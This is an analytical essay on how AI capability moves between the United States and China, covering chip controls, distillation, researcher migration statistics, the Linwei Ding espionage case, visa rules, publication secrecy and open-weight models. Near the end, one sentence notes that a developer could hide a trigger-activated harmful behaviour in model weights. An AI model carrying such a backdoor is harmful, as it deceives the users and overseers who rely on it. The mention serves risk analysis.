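Chip controls can also make distillation more tempting. If they cut the developer in the example from 200 units to 140, it now needs Claude's answers and has a reason to open false accounts, but at 80 units the answers no longer help. China's largest companies have chips at home and more abroad, so they are probably closer to 140 than to 80, and tighter chip controls could increase unauthorised distillation for a while.

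Paid access can replace chips more directly when a company only wants to use a model. When a Chinese engineer uses Claude through a transfer station to write a program, the computation runs on chips in an American company's data centre. No hardware crosses a border, and the engineer's employer keeps its own chips free for training.

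## Researchers who move between the two countries

A company that obtains chips still has to decide what to run on them. Developers spend most of their compute on experiments, and researchers who have seen many fail can save a new employer from repeating them. Such researchers are very valuable to a rival, although most researchers who leave China for the United States don't go back.

### What a researcher carries

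Published papers mostly describe methods that worked. Someone who has trained large models also remembers what didn't, such as a network design that looked promising in a small test but failed in a large one. Suppose a developer has 20 ideas to test, each test takes the same amount of compute, and only two of the ideas help. If a new colleague already knows that 12 of the other 18 fail, the developer can skip those tests and use 60% less compute. This knowledge is most useful to a company that is short of compute, as Chinese developers are.

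Experience also gives people judgement. They may notice early that a training run is going wrong, or suspect that a good score comes from a faulty test. They know whom to call and whom to hire. An opinion article in The Stanford Review, a student publication, argues that Chinese graduates of American universities took home "the tacit art of doing research". That is plausible but very hard to measure, because outsiders can't count the experiments that this knowledge let a company skip.

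A stolen file can contain a chip design too detailed for any researcher to memorise, but it can't show why the design fails in a new setting. Researchers' knowledge of particular methods may be out of date within a year, but their ability to find new ones lasts much longer.

American trade-secret law can protect information that an employee has memorised, but it is far easier for a former employer to prove that someone copied 2,000 pages than that they remembered a failed experiment. Employees may also use their general skills in their next job, and California, where many of the leading AI companies are based, refuses to enforce most agreements not to work for a competitor.

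### What conference papers can show

Most figures on where AI researchers work come from the author lists of NeurIPS, a leading annual machine learning conference. Analysts treat the country where each author earned a first degree as the author's country of origin, and record where the author works now. MacroPolo, a now-closed think tank, did this for the 2019 and 2022 conferences. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, which Damien Ma and Binyi Yang published in September 2026, does the same for more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors at the 2025 conference.

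The table combines its figures for 2022 and 2025 with those for 2019 from Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*

| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took their first degree in China | 29% | 46% | 57% |
| Work in the United States | 59% | 46% | 34% |
| Work in China | 11% | 27% | 41% |
| Work in China, among those with a Chinese first degree | 37% | 57% | 69% |

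The Economist also counted first authors of papers at the 2025 conference and found 2,152 in China and 1,810 in the United States, the first time China had led. In machine learning, the first author has usually done most of the work and is often a doctoral student, so a country with many students does well on this measure. Students make up 47% of China's AI researchers but only about 30% in the West, according to Digital Science, a data firm. The firm counts 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States, as reported in 凤凰网's *华盛顿邮报：全球AI精英六成来自中国，最强论文也都出自中国* (2026).

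Some Chinese readers took the first-author chart to mean that China had overtaken the United States in AI. *中国AI真的超过美国了吗？* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, objected that the chart shows where research papers come from and doesn't measure a country's overall strength in AI.

A more serious problem is that the most valuable researchers may not publish at all. OpenAI and Anthropic keep many of their methods secret, so an engineer who trains their best models may never publish at NeurIPS. Chinese academics often need conference papers for promotion, and Chinese companies publish more about their models. Both raise China's share of authors without increasing the number of people who can train a frontier model.

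American companies employ many Chinese-trained researchers, but conference figures don't show how many of them work on the most advanced models, and the little evidence from inside the companies is mixed. About 35% of NeurIPS authors at American institutions earned their first degree in China. The Economist checked 483 people credited on OpenAI's GPT-5 and found that only 15% had any Chinese degree, but the list included marketing, design and management staff. On a leaked list of the first researchers in Meta's "superintelligence" laboratory, half were described as coming from China.

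### Why most stayed although China's share grew

Matt Sheehan, who helped create the MacroPolo dataset, revisited its 2019 sample with Sophie Zhuang. Of the 675 authors in the sample, 100 had earned their first degree in China and were studying or working at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had moved to Chinese ones and three had gone to other countries. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies and 40 were professors.

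The sample has only 100 people, so even if it was random, the true share who went to Chinese institutions could be anywhere from about 5% to 18%. Sheehan and Zhuang also selected people by where their employer had its headquarters, so someone at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing could count as working for an American institution. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with a mass return to China.

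The ten who went to Chinese institutions were an unusually influential group. Two founded companies, two took leading jobs at large technology companies and five became professors at top universities. One of the founders was Yang Zhilin, who finished a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, returned to China and started Moonshot AI in 2023. His career may matter more to the American lead than the other 99 combined, so a retention rate is a poor measure of how much capability has moved.

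The Carnegie study of 2025 authors found that 69% of Chinese-trained researchers now work in China, but most of that 69% never left. This is consistent with Sheehan and Zhuang's result, because they followed people who were already in the United States, whereas Carnegie looked at all the Chinese-trained authors in its sample, including those who had never worked or studied abroad.

NeurIPS accepted 1,428 papers in 2019 and 5,823 in 2025, enough growth for the number of Chinese-trained authors to rise in both countries. If Sheehan's sample was typical, the 2019 conference had up to 5,500 authors, including about 800 Chinese-trained people at American institutions and 600 at Chinese ones. Applying Carnegie's shares and The Economist's 35% to the 2025 author list gives about 3,000 at American institutions and 10,000 at Chinese ones. The American group almost quadrupled, while the Chinese group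 grew about seventeenfold. These figures are rough, and an author in 2025 may be less exceptional than one in 2019 because the conference is four times the size. But they show how the United States can keep nearly all the Chinese researchers it has and still employ a falling share of the total.

Newer graduates may also be more willing to return. The Economist found that 28% of Chinese NeurIPS authors with graduate degrees from abroad were back in China in 2025, up from 12% in 2019. This group includes people who studied outside the United States, so the increase doesn't contradict the figure of 10 in 100. But it suggests that the class of 2019 may not be a reliable guide to people who arrive today. MacroPolo (2019) warned that figures on where researchers go to work lag behind policy changes, because the current workforce reflects decisions people made years earlier.

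### The 30-to-1 figure

Carnegie's most quoted number is a 30-to-1 ratio. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) presented it as 30 Chinese researchers working in the United States for every one who "made the opposite journey". Prokerala's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) described that journey as a "reverse move from the United States to China".

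The ratio in the original source counts people by the country they are in, not by moves during 2025. Carnegie calls it a balance of "talent flows", but describes the equivalent for 2022 as "46 Chinese-origin in U.S. for every 1 U.S.-origin in China". Origin means the country of a person's first degree. Yang Zhilin took his first degree at Tsinghua University in Beijing and his doctorate in Pittsburgh, so he wouldn't count on either side of the ratio once he was back in China. A Chinese citizen who went to college in Michigan and then took a job in Shanghai would count as U.S.-origin. The ratio shows that China attracts very few people who began their studies in the United States. That is a fair measure of China's appeal to foreigners, but not of how many Chinese researchers go home.

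Carnegie's "net gain" of 2,145 researchers for the United States and "net loss" of 1,729 for China probably compare where people first studied with where they work now, perhaps twenty years later. If so, they don't show how many researchers moved in 2025. About 34% of the 10,280 authors Carnegie counted worked in the United States, and 13% had studied there first. The difference is roughly 2,160 people, close to the reported gain. The same subtraction gives China a loss of about 1,640, which is also consistent with the reported figure, allowing for rounding.

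Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Fortune* that Stanford University's AI Index found the flow of AI experts into the United States slowing to a trickle. The number already working there could stay high for years if few leave, so a yearly count of arrivals would show a change sooner than the total would.

### Where DeepSeek's authors came from

Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart avoided some of the problems with conference data by tracing the careers of everyone who wrote DeepSeek's main papers. Their June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution covers 356 authors on seven papers, up from 223 on the first five. They could establish where 271 of the 356 had worked or studied. Of those, 145 (53.5%) had never been affiliated with an institution outside China, and another 80 had been affiliated with an American one.

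Most of those 80 now work in China. Of the 13 who had spent at least five years in the United States, most had gone home, and people with longer stays were no more likely to remain in the United States. Johnston and Zegart conclude that the country has a retention problem, because American institutions "train researchers who leave".

DeepSeek's author lists can't support that conclusion. The study measured how many people were in China, but only among those who had worked on a Chinese company's papers, so a Chinese graduate who stayed at Google would not be in the data. Sheehan and Zhuang's design has the opposite limit, since they started with people in the United States and can't count anyone who left before 2019. Their study is still much better evidence on retention because it follows people forward from a time when nobody knew who would leave.

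The Hoover study is more useful for finding out how much DeepSeek owes to American training. Its earlier version, Johnston and Zegart's *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, found that 24% of DeepSeek's authors had American ties and that 63% of those had spent just one year in the country. Someone can learn a lot in a year as a visiting student, but probably less than in a doctorate followed by a job at OpenAI.

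The people with American experience may matter out of proportion to their number. They average 4,108 citations each, the highest of any group in the study, though a few heavily cited researchers could account for much of that mean. The median for all authors is 681. Citation counts are also a circular measure of what people brought to DeepSeek, because the company's own papers became famous in 2025 and raised their authors' totals.

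Of the 31 people who worked on all seven papers, ten have spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions. That is about a third, compared with more than half of all authors whose history is known, so the core of the company seems to have more foreign experience than the rest. Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* therefore goes too far in describing the DeepSeek team as "entirely educated in China". The Economist's narrower claim, that none of R1's core contributors had a foreign degree, could still be true, because someone can have an American affiliation from a visit or an internship.

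Even these author lists are incomplete. Stanford HAI, an AI research institute that published a brief on the 2025 study, points out that DeepSeek's first paper listed 86 authors and another 53 contributors without authorship credit. The unnamed engineers who keep a training run going could have a different background from the researchers who write it up. Still, the finding about home-grown staff is strong enough to matter for policy, because most of DeepSeek's known authors would have had the same career even if the United States had turned away every Chinese student for the past decade.

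### Recruitment programmes and senior hires

China's government has been trying to bring scientists home since at least 2008, when it launched the Thousand Talents Plan. A successor, the Qiming Plan, offers salaries of more than 700,000 yuan (about $100,000), research grants and help with housing, according to The Economist. Beijing has also created a visa for foreign scientists.

Accepting such an offer is legal in itself. The American complaints concern scientists who hid a second job from their employer or the government, and recruits who brought confidential material with them. The programmes pay much less than the leading American AI companies, so they are more attractive to professors than to OpenAI's engineers. Shi, Liu and Wang studied the Thousand Talents scheme for young scientists in a 2023 paper in *Science* and found that its recruits were good but generally not at the very top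 of their fields. The recruits published more after returning, largely because they had more research funding and bigger teams. If AI researchers are similar, part of what China gains comes from its own spending on them.

Chinese companies can pay more than the state, and they have hired some senior people from American laboratories. ByteDance recruited Wu Yonghui, a Google vice-president, in 2025 to lead basic research in its AI division. That December, Tencent made Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher known for his work on agents, its chief AI scientist. *Is China winning the AI talent race?*, by Fowler, Dicker and Zhang, describes a "steady but quiet stream" of such departures.

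A few hires like these could transfer more useful knowledge than hundreds of new graduates. These researchers have seen how a leading company chooses its experiments and can teach that to a whole department. But outsiders have no good way to separate a new chief scientist's contribution from that of the company's existing chips, data and engineers. Both companies were building large models before these appointments, so a better model afterwards wouldn't show what the new arrival added.

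### The Linwei Ding case

The best-documented case of an insider taking AI secrets to China is that of Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal Google Cloud account, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's own AI chips, the systems built around those chips and around Nvidia-type graphics processors, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together on one model.

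During those months Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up. He then founded his own company in China and told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He also applied to a talent programme in Shanghai, writing that he would help China develop computing infrastructure "on par with the international level". In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

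Police arrested Ding, a former Google engineer, in March 2024 on four counts of stealing trade secrets (Tucker, 2024, *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms*). Prosecutors later expanded the case to seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Unlike trade secret theft, economic espionage requires proof that the person intended or knew that a foreign government would benefit. In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts, which the Justice Department announced as the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage.

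Less than seven months after that conviction, on 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding meant to help China's government, according to The Standard's *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*. He let the theft counts stand but called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The prosecution had shown ties to Chinese companies, but The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* stresses that a company in China is not the same as the Chinese state.

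Ding could have received up to ten years for each theft count. Miller (2026) reports in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* that Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine. Ding is appealing.

In October the State Department nevertheless sanctioned the start-up investor MiraclePlus, three of its funds and Ding's company. Americans may no longer make significant investments in them, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The law behind the sanctions covers people who engage in or benefit from significant theft of trade secrets, so the department didn't have to prove that Beijing was involved.

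The case shows that one engineer can copy a great deal of valuable material over almost a year, but it is much weaker evidence that AI capability reached a rival. The Justice Department describes Ding's promises to investors but no working supercomputer, and building one from Google's designs would take a chip factory and a large team, who would be new to those designs. Mahmood, who regards foreign staff at American AI companies as a major danger, can cite Ding as an example, but the case doesn't show how common such theft is, because a careful thief might never be caught.

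Companies can make this kind of theft harder without considering where employees were born, by limiting who may open sensitive files and investigating large uploads to personal accounts. But researchers who leave would still remember which experiments had failed.

### Qian Xuesen and the China Initiative

The United States has tried before to stop a scientist's knowledge from reaching China. Qian Xuesen came from China in 1935, became one of America's leading rocket scientists and helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. He applied for American citizenship in 1949. The following year the FBI accused him of having belonged to the Communist Party, and he lost his security clearance. When he tried to leave for China, officials detained him and restricted his movements for five years, even though the government had also ordered his deportation. The government let him go in 1955, during negotiations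 over Americans held in China.

By the time Qian returned to China, much of the secret information he had known was out of date. But he knew how to organise a research programme and train engineers, and he went on to lead China's development of missiles and help it put a satellite into orbit in 1970. People often cite his story as a warning against driving scientists away, but it is less clear how much later China would have built those missiles without him, because the Soviet Union supplied it with rockets and advisers in the late 1950s. Qian also knew things about rocketry that almost nobody else in China knew. Few researchers would be as hard to replace there today, when more than half of DeepSeek's known authors have never worked abroad.

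Critics draw the same lesson from the China Initiative, after which departures of China-born scientists rose by about 75%. Sheehan and Zhuang write that many of the high-profile cases against Chinese researchers collapsed. They cite a 2021 survey in which 42% of Chinese university researchers felt that the U.S. government had racially profiled them. Engineers also told Sheehan and Zhuang that customs officers had seized and searched their acquaintances' electronic devices.

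Departures could have risen sharply even though 87 of the 100 AI researchers stayed, because a large increase in a low rate can still leave it low. Losing 13 people in 100 over six years works out at about 2.3% a year. If the rate would have been 1.3% without the prosecutions and visa troubles, a 75% rise would bring it to 2.3%, and about five or six more people out of every 100 would leave over the six years. Nobody has measured that starting rate for AI researchers, and their prospects in American companies may have made them less likely to leave than scientists in other fields. But the example shows that the United States can drive away a significant number of people while keeping the great majority.

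### American visas and fees

Visa rules now probably affect who comes more than prosecutions do. A proclamation that Donald Trump signed in May 2020 bars many Chinese graduate students and researchers who have studied at, worked at or received money from an institution that supports China's "military-civil fusion strategy", its policy of sharing technology between civilians and the armed forces. It doesn't apply to undergraduates or permanent residents. CSET estimated in February 2021 that the rule could keep out 3,000 to 5,000 Chinese graduate students a year. Carnegie lists the rule and better jobs in China among the reasons more Chinese researchers stay home. Ma has called for the rule's repeal, according to 凤凰网.

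The administration has since made conflicting statements about Chinese students. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to "aggressively revoke" the visas of some of them, and three months later Trump said he would welcome 600,000 Chinese students, far more than the 2019 peak of 372,000 reported by the Quincy Institute. The Economist reported that Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students in 2025, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked the university to document researchers' links to China.

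In September 2025 Trump also introduced a $100,000 fee, initially for one year, on new applications for the H-1B, the main visa for skilled foreign workers. Officials later explained that it didn't apply to people already in the country who were changing from a student visa. A company could therefore hire a Chinese graduate of Stanford without paying the fee, but would owe $100,000 for a similar person coming from Beijing. That is small compared with a leading researcher's salary at a company like OpenAI, but it could easily prevent a university laboratory or a new company from making the hire.

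The 2019 group gives a rough idea of what a ban on Chinese students would do. If the United States had kept out those 100 people, it would have lost the 87 who stayed, most of whom would presumably have worked in China or a third country. In return, it would have denied American training to the ten who went to Chinese institutions. On those figures, a ban makes sense only if training the ten was worth more to China than having the other 87 would have been. That could be true if one of the ten founded Moonshot. But nobody can identify a future Yang Zhilin from visa applications, and he might well have started a company without studying in Pittsburgh.

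The case for openness is weaker if people who arrive now are more likely to return home. Even at The Economist's rate of 28%, though, most would stay abroad. The case for restriction is stronger for a small number of experienced staff who know how the newest models are trained. A student visa rule misses them, because many already have green cards or American passports. Paying them well and making it easy for their families to settle would probably do more to keep them.

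### Chinese limits on leaving

China restricts movement in the other direction. Beijing introduced new entry and exit rules in 2026, but it could already keep researchers at home under the Exit and Entry Administration Law of 2012. Article 12 forbids citizens to leave if a central government department decides that they may endanger national security or interests. The law doesn't define that danger, so officials could apply the article to someone who knows how DeepSeek trains its models.

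Chinese officials and companies have also used less formal methods to limit travel. In early 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. *The Information* reported that DeepSeek had asked some employees to hand in their passports. Chinese leaders evidently think their companies have knowledge worth protecting too, which is hard to reconcile with the view that those companies mostly copy.

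These limits might help China keep people who would otherwise leave, but they could also discourage those it wants to attract. A Chinese engineer in California who is considering an offer from Beijing has to think about whether they could return to California if the job doesn't work out. Foreigners may have the same worry even if the rules don't apply to them. There are no figures yet on how many people have turned down a job for this reason. It would also be hard to tell how many Chinese researchers stay at home because of the limits, since more of them now choose to stay anyway.

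## Published research and open-weight models

Anyone with an internet connection can read a paper or download an open-weight model, so capability can reach a rival without a researcher changing jobs. American officials were already worried about scientific openness in the early 1980s, when some feared that American universities were helping the Soviet Union build better weapons. In response, the Defense Department and the National Science Foundation sponsored a study by the National Academy of Sciences.

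### The Corson report and NSDD-189

*Scientific Communication and National Security*, a 1982 National Academies report, concluded that the Soviet Union had acquired a great deal of American technology with military uses, but that scientific communication was "a very small part" of the transfer. None of the well-documented losses had involved open science. The panel, led by former Cornell University president Dale Corson, heard secret briefings from the CIA, the FBI and the Defense Intelligence Agency, and six members with higher clearances saw more.

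The evidence on papers alone was thinner than that conclusion suggests. Intelligence officials estimated that Soviet-bloc intelligence services had collected about 70% of the technology, using both open and secret methods. They attributed most of the rest to legal purchases and publications, without separating the two. Their smallest figure, "a very small percentage", covered only exchanges of scientists and students. In *Memorandum from the Intelligence Subpanel*, Deutch, Killian and colleagues (1982) also acknowledged that the agencies had not looked specifically at open communication. The Soviet Union employed perhaps 100,000 people to sort foreign technical literature, but the panel members doubted that this was an effective way to transfer technology.

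Before 1985, U.S. officials used export rules to keep dozens of unclassified papers out of conferences that foreigners attended, and scientific societies protested, according to Physics Today. The White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), a presidential directive known as NSDD-189, set a clearer rule. The results of federally funded fundamental research stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". An agency that considers some of this research dangerous must classify it, and can't restrict access to unclassified work unless a statute allows it. The Pentagon reaffirmed this policy in 2008, after its agencies had tightened access following the attacks of September 2001, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Renounces Security Restrictions on Unclassified Research*.

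The U.S. government now restricts research partnerships more than publication. In July 2026 the National Science Foundation replaced case-by-case approval with a complete ban on projects with flagged Chinese institutions and their employees (Quaggin, *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions*, 2026). In October the Pentagon announced that certain American universities had ended or fixed problematic ties to institutions on a similar list. China's Ministry of Commerce called such measures discriminatory (People's Daily, *China urges U.S. to stop discriminatory measures against Chinese research institutions*, 2026). The rules do not stop Chinese scientists from reading published American research.

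### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Some of the Corson panel's reasoning applies well to AI. The agencies worried most about the know-how that visitors gained by working in a laboratory for months, because scientific papers generally leave it out. Deutch and colleagues also found that more information flowed to the Soviet Union than came back, and attributed this to America's lead in most fields of science. A leading country would expect such an imbalance even without espionage.

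Chinese developers can use published research far more easily than Soviet engineers could. Soviet weapons designers had little incentive to innovate, and secrecy kept scientists from sharing what they learned. DeepSeek's engineers can test an idea from a new paper on their own chips within days, and most of them trained in China's strong research system. So the panel's finding that papers did little harm doesn't automatically apply to AI.

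The main AI research happens mostly at companies. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 notable AI models released in 2025, 87 built by companies and one by a university. NSDD-189 covers federally funded research at universities and laboratories, and its definition of fundamental research excludes proprietary work. The directive therefore neither protects nor restricts most of what OpenAI and Anthropic discover with their own money.

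Open-weight models have no close Cold War equivalent. The nearest item on the panel's list of channels is the sale of a "turn-key plant", a factory that the seller hands over ready to run. But a seller has to build a new plant for each customer, whereas a developer can give the same weights to everyone at almost no cost.

### What a paper leaves out

A good paper on a training method explains the idea, gives the equations and reports how well it worked. A reader who wants to use the method still has to write or find the code, get suitable data, choose many settings that the paper may not mention, and find out whether the method works at a larger scale. A method that saves compute on a model with one billion weights may save nothing on one with a trillion, and only a company that has paid for the larger run knows whether it does. Papers also usually leave out the failed attempts that the researchers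 remember.

| What the developer releases | What outsiders get | What they still lack |
|---|---|---|
| A product, with no paper | Evidence that something works, and outputs to study | The method |
| A paper | The method and selected results | Often the code and data, and usually the failures |
| A paper with training code | A working version of the method | The data, and compute to run it at full size |
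| Open weights | The finished model and its exact design | The training data and the failures |
| Weights, training code and data | Most of what they need to repeat the training | Compute and experience |

Few leading models reach the last row. Stanford HAI found that developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without training code, and only four with fully open-source code. Developers also did not disclose the size, amount of training data or training duration of several of the most expensive models, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

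Chinese developers are secretive about some of the same things. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Xiong, Liang and Bommasani, 2025) scored companies out of 100 for how much they disclose, and the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of that fall may come from the new questions and companies added in 2025. Alibaba and DeepSeek, which the index covered for the first time, both finished in the bottom half although they publish weights. Companies disclosed least about training data, compute and how people use their models.

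### How quickly rivals reproduce a breakthrough

Outsiders have reproduced some important results quickly, even without a full description. Google DeepMind demonstrated AlphaFold 2 at a protein-prediction competition in late 2020. Within seven months, a University of Washington team led by David Baker came close to matching it, with little public information to work from, according to Epoch AI. The team released its program, RoseTTAFold, before DeepMind published the full method and code.

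OpenAI released a preview of its o1 reasoning model in September 2024 but didn't publish the training recipe. DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model about ten weeks later and released R1 in January 2025. DeepSeek was probably working in the same direction before o1 appeared, since ten weeks is very little time to start from nothing. It had also described the reinforcement-learning method it used for R1 in a February 2024 paper, seven months before o1. The short interval between the two previews is therefore weak evidence of how much DeepSeek learned from OpenAI.

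These examples also include only successes. Nobody keeps a list of the secret methods that rivals have failed to work out, and some of those may be the most valuable. Epoch AI points out that MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. If published papers and rival products gave them everything they needed, they could skip most of those experiments.

### Learning that something is possible

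A rival may benefit from a breakthrough without learning how it works. Epoch AI calls this the "four minute mile" effect. Roger Bannister ran the first sub-four-minute mile in May 1954, and John Landy ran a faster one 46 days later. In AI, a developer that sees a competitor succeed can fund a project it would otherwise have considered too risky.

Suppose a project costs $10 million and would be worth $50 million if it worked. A company that gives it a 10% chance of working expects a return of $5 million and won't start. If a competitor's success raises that estimate to 50%, the expected return rises to $25 million and the project is worth trying. The company has learned no technical details, but it now has a reason to search for them.

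A product launch also often gives competitors clues about which research to pursue. When OpenAI announced o1, it said the model improved with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think before answering. Competitors could then concentrate on those two methods and drop other ideas.

It is hard to tell how large this effect is. Landy had been running the mile in close to four minutes for more than a year before Bannister's race, much as DeepSeek had been working on reinforcement learning before o1. A competitor's success is most useful to people who are nearly there, and they might have succeeded soon anyway. The Corson panel listed knowledge of progress in a field among the things foreign governments want, but withholding a paper doesn't hide that progress if the company still sells the product.

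### American companies publish less about their best work

The clearest evidence of a change comes from Google DeepMind. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the Financial Times reported in April 2025, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, that the company had tightened its publication rules. The new rules delayed "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes a researcher who could not imagine the company publishing "the transformer papers" today. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017. It is the network design behind nearly all language models, and the U.S. and Chinese AI industries are both built on it.

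Other companies have also become less open. Among the six companies the transparency index has scored every year, Meta and OpenAI fell from first and second in 2023 to last and second-to-last in 2025, according to Stanford University (2025). Meta didn't release a technical report for Llama 4, its main model that year.

Counts of conference papers show a smaller change. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that companies funded under 2% of papers in 2015 and over 11% in 2020, and that this share then fell by 14%. If the 14% is relative, the share is still above 9%. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026), a study of five AI conferences, also found that fewer papers had company authors after a peak between 2018 and 2021, though company papers were better documented. Conferences have grown so much that a slightly smaller share can still mean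 more papers. American companies seem to have held back their most useful results more than they have reduced their total output.

The effect on China depends on how long a rival would need to work out the method unaided. If a company withholds a paper for *E* months and a rival could reconstruct the method in *R* months without it, the longest delay it can cause is

min(*E*, *R*)

Delaying publication of a method by six months sets a rival back by at most six months, or by only three if the rival could work out the method on its own in three. DeepMind would have gained little by holding back its AlphaFold 2 paper for another year, because academic researchers had nearly caught up when it came out. But a method for keeping a large training run stable may leave no trace in the product, so a rival could need several years to work it out. Secrecy would then gain much more time, though it would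 also give the rival more reason to hire someone who knows the method.

### The dispute over NeurIPS

In 2026 NeurIPS, a leading conference, briefly closed this route to research coming from sanctioned Chinese institutions. In a handbook published on 23 March, it stated that reviewing or publishing a paper was a service that American law forbade it to provide to sanctioned institutions. The handbook linked to a Treasury search tool that covers several kinds of sanctions. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) counted dozens of Chinese entities in the database, while *中国学术界的这次集体发声意义深远* (Wang, 2026), an opinion article by a Chinese automation scientist, put the number at more than 800.

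The China Computer Federation responded on 25 March. It urged all Chinese computer scientists to stop reviewing for NeurIPS and submitting papers to it, and threatened to remove the conference from its list of recommended venues, according to Huanqiu's *中国科协、中国计算机学会发布声明* (2026). Chinese universities use that list when they judge academics' work.

Two days later the China Association for Science and Technology's *Statement* (2026) ended the association's funding for scholars to attend NeurIPS. The association also refused to count that year's NeurIPS papers as "representative achievements" in applications for its own projects, but promised to go on recognising their academic influence if the relevant Chinese societies evaluated them fairly. The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026) overstated the change by reporting that the association would no longer recognise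 the papers.

NeurIPS withdrew the rule the same day. NeurIPS now bars only people and organisations on the Treasury's main blacklist, which Baptista of Reuters says is often used against militants and drug traffickers. In its apology, NeurIPS (2026) blamed "miscommunication between the NeurIPS Foundation and our legal team" and said it had never intended to restrict participation beyond what the law required.

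The Chinese association kept its position after the apology, and an experienced Chinese reviewer told The Wire China that many colleagues had decided not to submit because they feared it would look "politically incorrect" and hurt their careers. National scientific bodies also asked the organisers of Chinese AI conferences how to make those events more competitive. Wang sees the protest as a defence of China's academic sovereignty and the rule as part of a series that includes a professional society's limits on Huawei reviewers in 2019.

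The original rule would have done little to protect American knowledge. NeurIPS puts accepted papers online, so Huawei's engineers could still have read American work, while Americans would have seen less of Huawei's. Many of the conference's papers now come from China, and in 2025 Tsinghua University replaced Google as the largest contributor. If Chinese researchers move their best work to conferences in China, American researchers will have to follow those as well.

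The Quincy Institute found that joint American and Chinese papers on advanced neural networks had already fallen by 54% over ten years. American collaboration with the European Union across all subjects grew by 21% between 2017 and 2024, so the United States had not withdrawn from international science in general.

### Open weights as a route in both directions

American models gave Chinese developers an early start. Meta released Llama in 2023, and Chinese companies, universities and military-linked researchers soon adapted it. The Chinese start-up 01.AI used Llama's network design for its Yi model that year but trained the weights itself. DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models built on Llama and Qwen, although Luong mistakenly describes R1 itself as built on them.

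Since then the main flow has reversed. Luong reports that by March 2026 developers had published more than 100,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* cites figures from the ATOM project, a campaign for American open models, showing that Qwen's share of newly adapted open models rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026.

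These figures measure what developers modify, not how much people use the results. Many of the 100,000 versions are probably compressed copies or experiments that hardly anyone runs, and the 69% excludes closed models such as Claude and GPT. Sequoia, a venture capital firm that invests in American AI companies, thinks most American AI start-ups "seem to be" using Chinese weights somewhere, but gives no count. There is strong evidence that Chinese models have become the usual starting point for open development, but much weaker evidence about their share of all AI use.

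American developers also train their models on the outputs of Chinese ones. Thinking Machines, an American start-up, released its first open model, Inkling, in July 2026. It did the pre-training itself, then used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning. Nobody outside the company knows how much this improved Inkling, though imitation tends to help most at this early stage of post-training. Thinking Machines could do this lawfully, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs.

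If Beijing-based Moonshot trained Kimi on Claude's answers, as Anthropic alleges, Inkling may have gained some of Claude's ability through Kimi. Sequoia thinks American start-ups should have a more direct route and proposes that leading developers sell limited training rights to companies they have vetted. Sequoia's own investments could benefit from these sales, but the firm is right that current contracts can leave an American start-up freer to learn from a Chinese model than from an American one.

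Open weights are most useful to people with plenty of chips. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. At one byte per weight, a user would need about 20 H200 chips just to hold the model in memory. Moonshot, its developer, had to stop accepting new subscribers three days after launch because it had run out of computing capacity. According to a Bloomberg estimate that Luong cites, four large American technology companies spent at least $350 billion on AI equipment and buildings in 2025, while China's main cloud companies spent less than $40 billion. American companies can therefore run Chinese models on a scale that the models' developers may not be able to afford.

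American dependence on these models has risks. Models already downloaded would keep working if Beijing stopped new releases, but products built on them would gradually fall behind. Sequoia cites a Reuters report that Chinese authorities have discussed restricting foreign access to advanced models, although they have announced no policy. A developer could also give a model hidden harmful behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger, and a user can't rule this out by inspecting the weights.

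### Who would lose more from withholding research

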